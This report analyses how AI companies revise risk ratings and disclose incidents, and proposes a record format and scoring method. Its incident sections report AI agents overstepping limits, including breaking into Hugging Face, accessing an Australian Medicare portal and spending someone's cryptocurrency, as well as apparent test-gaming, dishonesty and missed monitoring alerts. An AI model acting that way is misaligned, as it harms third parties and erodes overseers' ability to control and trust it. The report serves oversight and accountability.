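OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was. During that time, it acted on the suspicion by pausing activities that did not meet its new security rules and monitoring the model's use of tools. If it had waited for proof, it would have been developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

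The cost-loss rule from weather forecasting gives a rough idea of how suspicious a company should be before it acts. Suppose that precautions cost $500 million in delays and computing, that severe harm would cost $200 billion, and that a model with the dangerous ability but no extra safeguards has a 2% chance of causing it. (All three figures are invented, and the precautions are assumed to work.) If the model has the ability, the expected loss is $4 billion:

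0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion

Precautions are then worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is more than 12.5% ($500 million ÷ $4 billion). A company that puts the chance at 30% should act, and one that puts it at 5% should not. Either company could say "We cannot rule it out", so readers can't tell from the phrase whether precautions are worthwhile. A company could fix this by publishing even a rough probability.

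Critics can fairly call a precautionary rating unfalsifiable when there is no follow-up. "Cannot rule out" describes the company's evidence, so a year without harm can't prove the rating wrong. But it is usually possible to test whether the model has the ability. OpenAI answered that question for Astra within a month, and a government institute later provided independent support. The rating of Opus 4 remains unresolved, like a warning with no end date.

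The charge that ratings are self-serving has some support too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the Critical rating and the "AGI era" slogan from the same launch. A customer could take both as praise for the product. The Michael Dukakis Institute acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest, but objects that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI".

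However, the rating created difficulties for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also stop some legitimate security work, which many customers wanted the model for. A company that only wanted publicity could have promoted the test scores without assigning the rating.

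Those same costs give companies a motive to rate their models too low, which deserves at least as much attention as exaggeration. Rating a model too high wastes money and loses the company some credibility, but rating it too low may leave people without safeguards they need. In the clearest disagreement so far between a company and its outside reviewers, METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its research threshold months before Anthropic said so.

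## Incident disclosures of 2026

Companies assign risk levels before anything has gone wrong. After an incident they have to judge the danger again, usually before they know what happened, and publish a first account that they will probably need to revise. In 2026 most of these revisions made the incident look worse. In some cases investigators had learned more, and in others a company had been slow to tell people what it knew.

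### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public notice, and the account changed repeatedly over the next four months:

| Date | Who published | What was new | Effect on apparent severity |
|---|---|---|---|
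| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had reached some internal data | First assessment |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible | Mixed: no criminal was involved, but a leading developer had lost control of its models |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The unreleased model was never meant for the public; models had also used four accounts on other services | Mixed |
| July 29 | Hugging Face | Most of the agents' 17,600 actions had failed | Slightly lower |
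| August 5 | OpenAI | The trouble had begun in May, during training | Higher |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI had missed early signs; about 700 agents took part | Higher |
| November 16 | State of California | A lawsuit called the attack foreseeable | An allegation, with no new assessment of the damage |

Hugging Face's first notice was useful even though the company could not name the attacker. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which was sensible whoever was responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to the police. When OpenAI came forward five days later, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

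*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, found on July 20 that its own agents were to blame, and announced this the next day. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That sounds more vigilant than the later timeline, in which the alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's notice.

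OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discloses that an internal team had already noticed related behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The largest upward revision therefore concerned OpenAI's supervision of its models, while the known damage at Hugging Face changed much less.

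The explanation of the models' motive also changed. In July OpenAI thought the models had wanted the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the models already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In August OpenAI still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", but agreed that worries about scoring had kept many agents going. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has them.

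OpenAI handled the text of its July account well, adding dated updates above the original and leaving the original readable. Anyone could see that the "pre-release model" of July 21 had become an "internal-only research prototype" on July 28, and who had made the change. In 2009, by contrast, WHO edited its description of a pandemic without marking the edit. Hugging Face published its fuller account separately and left its first notice unchanged. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, collects a dozen reports on the break-in under one entry dated July 11, which hides the two months of trouble beforehand.

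METR's investigation was independent only within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR reported that it had marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's own report, and its scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's internal investigation. METR also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

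That criticism is fair, but the access improved. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

### OpenAI's list of misbehaviour cases

On September 4, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In late July the company had said it knew of nothing else as severe as the break-in. The wiki posts don't contradict that statement, but the public learned about them from the researchers rather than from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as admitting it was "past time" to define when it would share such incidents.

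OpenAI published the standard on September 16, along with six more cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company promised to publish a case within six business days if it was ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needed a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, can take longer. Employees who think the company is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior leaders.

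By October 16 the list had reached 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four newest all dated from June, that OpenAI had marked two of them "critical", and that it learned of three only in August or September. In one, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency on June 26. OpenAI found out in September and published the case in October, about 16 weeks after it happened.

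The new deadlines would not have prevented most of that delay, because they apply only after staff have found and sorted a case. A company can therefore meet a six-day deadline and still report something four months old. OpenAI was much faster with a case from October 6, which was on the list within ten days.

A growing list also gives a misleading impression of the trend. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but someone who saw six added in September and four in October might think the agents were getting worse. The list grew because OpenAI was searching its old records more thoroughly. Even the date of the earliest case is uncertain, since Forlini puts it in January, while Fried and Sabin mention one from the previous October.

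The additions did not replace earlier entries, so the list preserves what OpenAI has admitted. It is less useful to people who may be affected. For example, one of the critical cases involved 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website, but OpenAI did not name the website, so readers could not tell which country it belonged to.

### The Australian Medicare breach

Australia was one country that learned, though slowly, of an incident affecting it. An OpenAI model researching health costs had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

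| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The model gains access |
| August | OpenAI discovers it |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government department's general address |
| September 22 | Officials get a technical briefing |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| October 6 | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

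Sources give different dates for OpenAI's breach of the Australian health department website. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives July 18. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gives June, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the notification, which puts the breach on June 18. The Associated Press story probably has the wrong month.

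*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) places the discovery in August, so OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of those 84 days to find the breach and the remaining 10 to 40 to report it. Better monitoring is the remedy for the first delay, but the second was a decision, or a failure to make one, and is harder to excuse. On September 16, when OpenAI published its new standard and six other cases, the Australian public still had not heard about this one.

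The two sides also disagreed about severity. Albanese called the incident a hack and alleged that the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI mentioned only access to aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Forensic investigators were still examining the allegation in late September. Both sides reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" but still called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable". In its apology, OpenAI referred to government websites in the plural, which suggested that the incident involved more than one.

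### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The facts above, taken alone, suggest human error. Anthropic itself corrected that impression, and the correction raised the severity of the incidents, since repairing the configuration does not fix a reckless model.

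The same assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it did not cover a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model targeted a real software project. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the model's conduct in that test as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anyone who had read only the September document would have had a milder view of Anthropic's models than the company itself held a month later.

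### A ransomware figure that disappeared

Claims about AI threats can also be scaled back. In 2025, researchers from MIT's Sloan business school and the security company Safe Security released the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It covered more than 2,800 ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. The paper attributed 80.83% of the incidents recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI.

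People usually shortened this to the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, which is much stronger. A gang that used a chatbot only to polish its emails could count as using AI. The two decimal places are also spurious, because the result depends on how the researchers classified each gang. If they misclassified one large gang, all of its attacks would be miscounted.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows ransomware gangs, objected that the MIT Sloan paper claimed without evidence that almost every major gang used AI. The Register's *MIT Sloan quietly shelves AI ransomware study after researcher calls BS* (2025) reports that the school then replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated after recent reviews.

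This was a poor way to withdraw a warning. The original text was gone, and the note neither retracted the figure nor explained what was wrong with it. An official who had already put "80%" in a briefing would have learned of the change only by returning to the paper's web page, and still would not have known whether the true share was 60% or 2%.

### What repeated disclosures did to trust

As early as July, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that each new detail "somehow makes things seem worse", though he gave OpenAI some credit for coming forward quickly. AI executives demanded more information the same week. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it, and that its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions.

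Expecting the next disclosure to be worse was more reasonable here than in the experiments on the trend effect. Hohle and Teigen's fictional scientist gave a best estimate, which new evidence could raise or lower. A company's first incident report usually includes only what it has confirmed, so any later change in the numbers of affected accounts and missed alerts will almost certainly be an increase. OpenAI could have made the later disclosures less surprising by giving a range for what it expected to find, or at least by calling its early counts minimums.

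Officials reacted strongly, but it is hard to tell how much they were reacting to the disclosures rather than the incident itself. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first account, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. By mid-August, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its evidence. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that they thought the hack showed that the company was unable or unwilling to make its products safe. Hugging Face, the victim, was much friendlier, and its chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

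The Australian case is the best evidence that late notification does damage of its own. Prime Minister Albanese complained separately about the incident, the time OpenAI took to report it and the way it did so, although the information involved was not very sensitive. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling the inquiry that the company had work to do "to rebuild trust with the Australian people". He promised to report incidents immediately. A consultant quoted in the same article said such commitments came only when a parliament asked for them. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI had published an apology and a list of changes eight days before the hearing, though only after Albanese had made the breach public.

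Surveys add little evidence about how the incidents affected public trust. Quinnipiac found widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders in September, but there are no results for the same question from before July, so it is unknown how much of that distrust the incidents caused.

### Whether earlier warnings looked better founded

The incidents made people trust OpenAI less, but they made some warnings about AI more believable. Hugging Face said in its first notice that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how sceptics used to dismiss such scenarios because they required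 "magic", such as billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and how companies then bought that computing power in the ordinary way.

The warnings that agents would escape their developers' control and break into other people's systems should now count as correct, as should Anthropic's expectation in April that other companies' models would soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview. The incidents are much weaker evidence for warnings of extinction, because the damage was limited and people stopped the agents once they noticed them. Many security experts told Axios that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents, which would mean they were partly due to companies' carelessness.

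The Hugging Face attack surprised even people who study AI risk. In a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called it a major warning shot, perhaps the last. The claim that it may be the last is another warning that has not yet been proved right or wrong.

Earlier warnings could now be used in California's lawsuit against OpenAI to argue that the Hugging Face hack was foreseeable. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. In July OpenAI had called it "unprecedented". Both descriptions could be right, since an unprecedented attack can still be foreseeable. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents",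 about four times as many as OpenAI had listed a month earlier. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem.

If a court accepts that published warnings made the attack foreseeable, a company's own statements about danger could be used as evidence against it. That would encourage companies to take their warnings seriously, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to advise against publishing further warnings.

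## How to record and announce a revision

AI companies can adapt existing ways of publishing revisions. Computer-security teams and emergency services have used standard formats for years, and California and the European Union have rules for companies that change their safety frameworks, the documents that define their risk levels. But none of these formats or rules separates a change in the danger from a change in the estimate of it, so the record of a revised AI risk level needs additional entries.

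### Security advisories

A software company that finds a flaw in its product publishes an advisory, and often has to revise it later. OASIS, a standards organisation, developed the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) so that computers could read and compare these documents. Version 2.0 became an international standard in May 2025, according to OASIS (2025). A draft of the next version, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), requires every advisory to include these entries:

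| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that stays the same through every revision |
| Initial and current release dates | When the first and the present versions came out |
| Version | A number that rises with each release |
| Status | Draft, interim (expect rapid updates) or final (expect few or none) |
| Revision history | A date, a number and a short summary of the changes for each version |

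A publisher may not alter a version after releasing it, so even correcting a spelling mistake requires a new version. Under one of the two numbering systems allowed, the number also shows how much the change matters to readers. In version 2.1.3, the last digit rises for small corrections, the middle one for changes of content, and the first only when users have to check again whether they own an affected product. If AI companies numbered their revisions this way, customers would know from the number whether they had to do anything.

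CSAF has separate fields for the dates when a flaw was discovered, made public and first exploited. Readers of OpenAI's growing list of misbehaviour cases need similar dates to see that most of the incidents were old.

The draft also has separate forms for withdrawing an advisory and for replacing it. Both require a reason, and a replaced advisory must link to the new one. MIT Sloan's note about its ransomware paper would not have met either standard.

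The format's weak point is that the summary of changes can be as short as the publisher likes. A publisher could write only "Severity updated" and still follow the rules, but readers would not know whether the flaw had become more dangerous or the company had misjudged it.

### Emergency alerts

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a format for storm warnings, evacuation orders and other public alerts. In OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a revision is a new message rather than an edit to the old one. An Alert message starts a warning, an Update replaces it and a Cancel ends it. Update and Cancel messages identify the earlier message by its sender, identifier and time sent, so a system still phoning people about a false alarm can stop.

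CAP has separate codes for urgency, severity and certainty, which would have helped WHO in 2009. But the certainty codes are too coarse for AI. "Likely" means a probability above about 50%, and "Possible" covers almost everything below that, so a 5% risk and a 45% risk get the same label.

It can also be unclear why a warning ended. In OASIS's *EMERGENCY 31*, an entry on the format's list of open issues, committee members noted that Cancel is closer to "revoke" but could also apply to the event itself. A recipient may therefore not know whether the sender was wrong or the storm has passed. Anyone scoring the sender needs to know which, because a mistaken warning is a false alarm, while a warning that ended because the storm passed may be a hit.

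Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for organisations that send alerts, recommends using Cancel only as a last resort and prefers alerts that expire at a preset time, followed by an Update marked "All Clear". It also tells senders to remove finished alerts from their feeds after a day or two. This keeps stale warnings off people's phones, but senders then need a separate archive if anyone is to check their record.

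### Rejected entries in the CVE catalogue

Some entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, turn out to be wrong. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, allow the organisation responsible for an entry to reject it after publication, for example because no flaw exists, but require it to explain why. The manual for a CVE tool on Debian Linux warns that rejecting a published entry removes its original data. Readers can then see that there was a mistake, but not what the entry claimed.

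AI companies should copy the compulsory explanation but not the deletion. CVE's treatment of disputes is a better model, because a disputed entry stays in the catalogue with a tag and an explanation, and programme members must show both wherever they display the entry.

Organisations may rarely retract a published entry, even when a form exists for doing so. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, a security company's analysis of 2025, found that organisations had rejected only 85 CVE entries, which record software vulnerabilities, after publishing them. About 96% of rejections came before publication. Of the published entries that someone had disputed, only 18 were later rejected, and about 85% kept the "disputed" tag. Publishers may catch most errors early, but they may also find it easier to leave a doubtful entry alone, as AI companies seem to do with old ratings.

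Changes to the CVE rules do not apply to earlier entries, and the same principle would be sensible for AI risk scales. The rules include a revision history, but the entry for the newest version still has a placeholder date, "2026-mm-dd".

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and binds large developers of the most advanced models (the part on safety frameworks is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

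| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| Deadline after a change | Publish within 30 days of a "material modification" | Give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days |
| Justification | Required, and public | Required in the change log |
| Change log | Not required | Required, with a version number and date |
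| What the public sees | The framework, with explained redactions | A summary, where one is needed to manage the risk |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". Anthropic described several of its 2026 changes as clarifications, but a clarification can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The 30-day limit also lets a company rate a model under a new definition before the public has seen that definition.

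A larger gap is that the 30-day rule covers the framework but not the ratings. SB 53 requires a company to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If later tests show that an unchanged model's rating was wrong, nothing in this section expressly requires the company to correct it publicly. However, a company that leaves up a rating it knows is wrong might break the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU code goes further by also requiring companies to update their reports on individual models after material changes, though the public may see only a summary.

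Companies could build on existing documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve published company policies described how they would change. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy, includes a section for a change log.

### A record for AI risk levels

The record proposed here uses elements of all three formats. Most of it is based on judgement about past failures, because few experiments have tested how to announce a revision.

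| Entry | What to write | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new level | Both levels, with the version of the scale for each | Judgement, based on WHO's unmarked edit and companies' changing scales |
| Dates | When the company finished its tests, made its decision and published it | Judgement, based on the late disclosures of 2026 |
| Cause | A more capable model, better evidence, new safeguards or a new definition | Judgement, based on misreadings of Astra and Fable 5 |
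| Evidence | The tests, the results and who ran them | Judgement |
| Confidence | The probability that the model has the ability, and whether the rating is precautionary | Road-salting experiments and studies of blame |
| Action required | What the company and its customers must do, even if it is nothing | Judgement, based on the US terrorism colours |
| Next review | A date, and the most likely result | Practice for the date; experiments on revised forecasts for the likely result |

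The probability should appear next to the required action, because a low probability on its own led some students in the road-salting experiments to take too few precautions.

The record has a review date instead of an expiry date. An expiry date suits terrorism alerts because plots and anniversaries pass, but a model keeps its abilities. If a High rating expired because nobody renewed it, the safeguards might lapse too. If a review is missed, the level should stay in place and the record should show that the review is overdue. In METR's example, companies reassess their most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, which seems a reasonable default.

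An incident advisory needs the same entries, plus the date of the incident, the names of affected organisations where possible, and a label marking early counts as minimums. CSAF's "interim" status, which marks a document as likely to change, would also have suited OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Northfield is testing a model called Heron. Northfield rates a model Level 2 if it can break into an ordinary company's network without human help in at least half its attempts, and Level 1 if it can't.

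| | March 3, 2027 | April 9, 2027 | September 20, 2027 | January 12, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 to 2 | Stays at 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 (old scale) to 2 (new scale) |
| Cause | Better evidence | Better evidence | Better evidence | New definition |
| Probability of the ability | 30%, precautionary | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Evidence | Finished most steps of a break-in | Broke into 6 of 10 networks | Broke into 0 of 20 new networks | Nothing new |
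| Action | Restrict access | Keep restrictions | End restrictions in a month | None |
| Next review | April 14, 2027 | October 9, 2027 | March 20, 2028 | March 20, 2028 |

The first announcement is precautionary:

> Northfield has raised Heron from Level 1 to Level 2 as a precaution. In simulated break-ins, Heron completed most of the steps but never a whole break-in. Northfield estimates a 30% chance that Heron can break into an ordinary company's network unaided. Tests will finish by April 14, and the most likely result is a return to Level 1. Until then, only approved security firms can use Heron.

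The tests appear to confirm the suspicion. The level stays the same, but the reason for it has changed, so the record needs a new entry:

> Heron stays at Level 2, but the rating is no longer precautionary. Heron broke into 6 of 10 test networks without help. The model has not changed since March. Northfield now sees an 85% chance that Heron has this ability, and the restrictions continue. The next review is due by October 9.

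Five months later, outside testers find a mistake:

> Northfield has lowered Heron from Level 2 to Level 1. The model has not changed. The April result was wrong because Heron had seen solutions to the test networks during training. It broke into none of 20 new networks built by outside testers. Northfield now estimates a 5% chance that Heron has the ability. Restrictions end on October 20 unless reviewers find a fault in the new tests. The April rating stays in the record, marked as an error.

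A model that succeeded half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.5^20), while one that succeeded a tenth of the time would have a 12% chance (0.9^20). The definition of the level therefore has to include a success rate. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the testing did not bring out Heron's full ability.

Finally, Northfield changes its scale:

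> Heron moves from Level 1 to Level 2 only because Northfield has renumbered its scale. Models that help a skilled attacker but cannot work alone used to be in Level 1 and are now in Level 2. The old Level 2 is now Level 3. Northfield's estimate of Heron's abilities and the rules for using Heron have not changed.

Real companies will face this problem because the EU code, as quoted in METR's survey of policies, requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. A company following the code therefore has to add a tier when a model reaches the top one. Northfield should leave Heron's earlier entries on the old scale and publish new ratings on both scales for perhaps a year.

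### Whether to show the previous level

Showing the old level is honest, but because of the trend effect, readers who see Heron rise from 1 to 2 may expect 3 next. If Northfield left out the old level, journalists would find it anyway, and people might then suspect Northfield of hiding it, as critics suspected WHO after its unmarked edit.

Showing a longer history of ratings may help. In Hohle and Teigen's 2019 experiments, the trend effect disappeared when people saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend. Heron's record by September is 1, 2, 1, which should have a similar effect. A longer history won't help a company whose ratings have only risen, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have, and a long list of rises might make readers expect more.

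Relying on an explanation has less support, because considering reasons for a revision did not remove the effect in those experiments. Northfield should still give the cause, because readers need it to tell whether a revision reflects a more dangerous model or a better test.

The most promising remedy is to tell readers what to expect next. In Maglio and Polman's research, rises and falls stopped feeling different when people believed that there would be no further revision. A company can promise that only if it believes it, and after a precautionary rise it usually should expect another revision. If there is a 30% chance that Heron has the ability, decisive tests have a 70% chance of clearing it. The most likely next change is therefore downwards, the opposite of what the trend effect leads people to expect. This also provides a check on the company. If its 30% ratings almost never come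 down, either its probabilities are too low or it isn't doing the follow-up tests.

On present evidence, the best layout puts the new level and the likely next change in the opening sentences and the full history directly below. No experiment has tested any of these remedies on AI risk levels, so a company should try its wording on a few hundred readers before adopting it.

### Scoring the record

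Anyone can score warnings that state a probability. The usual measure is the mean squared error, also called the Brier score. For each warning, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average the results. Zero is perfect. If a company issues ten warnings at 10% and one comes true, its score is

(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.09

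If it had stated 90% each time, its score would have been much worse:

(9 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.73

The false alarm ratio is 90% in both cases, so it cannot tell the careful forecaster from the overconfident one.

The Brier score does less to expose complacency about rare dangers. A company that put all ten risks at 0% would score 0.10, hardly worse than 0.09. But suppose precautions cost $1 million per warning and prevent a $20 million loss in the one real case. Acting on all ten warnings would cost $10 million, and ignoring them would cost $20 million. A published score should therefore come with an estimate of what people would have gained or lost by acting on the warnings.

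Scoring whether the model had the ability is better than scoring whether harm followed, because safeguards may have prevented the harm. If the September tests are right, Heron lacked the ability all along. Northfield's 30% in March then scores 0.09 (0.3²), and its 85% in April scores 0.72 (0.85²). Northfield's mistake was the confident confirmation, although critics would probably mock the precautionary rating as a false alarm. Someone other than Northfield should decide which answer was right and be free to reopen the question if better tests appear.

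### How scoring could discourage warnings

If only published warnings count, a company can protect its score by keeping quiet, much as tornado forecasters reduced their false alarms after 2011 by warning less. The remedy is to require a probability for every ability that a company tracks in every model, whether or not it raises the level. Silence then no longer helps. A company that believes there is a 30% chance of danger can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 30% and 0.30 if it states 0%:

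0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30

Companies may still fear lawsuits more than a bad score. SB 53 offers some protection, because its ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A dated record of the evidence would help a company prove both. The exemption does not cover claims under other laws.

### Signs that people have stopped listening

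Recipients may ignore warnings even when a good score shows that they deserve attention, so a company could also measure how quickly recipients act. After an advisory like Hugging Face's, it could measure the share of users who replaced their access tokens within two days. If that share fell from 60% to 40% over several equally urgent advisories, recipients might be losing trust or patience. Other signs would be customers cancelling their alerts or waiting for outside confirmation before they act. These measures also involve judgement, but the tornado studies suggest that records of what people did are more reliable than their answers about what they would do.

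Slower action can also have innocent causes. Software maintainers may have a backlog, and some customers may correctly decide that an advisory does not affect them. Asking a sample of those who did not act for their reasons would help to tell these cases apart. The company should also watch for customers who begin running their own checks when it has announced nothing, which would suggest that they no longer trust it to warn them.
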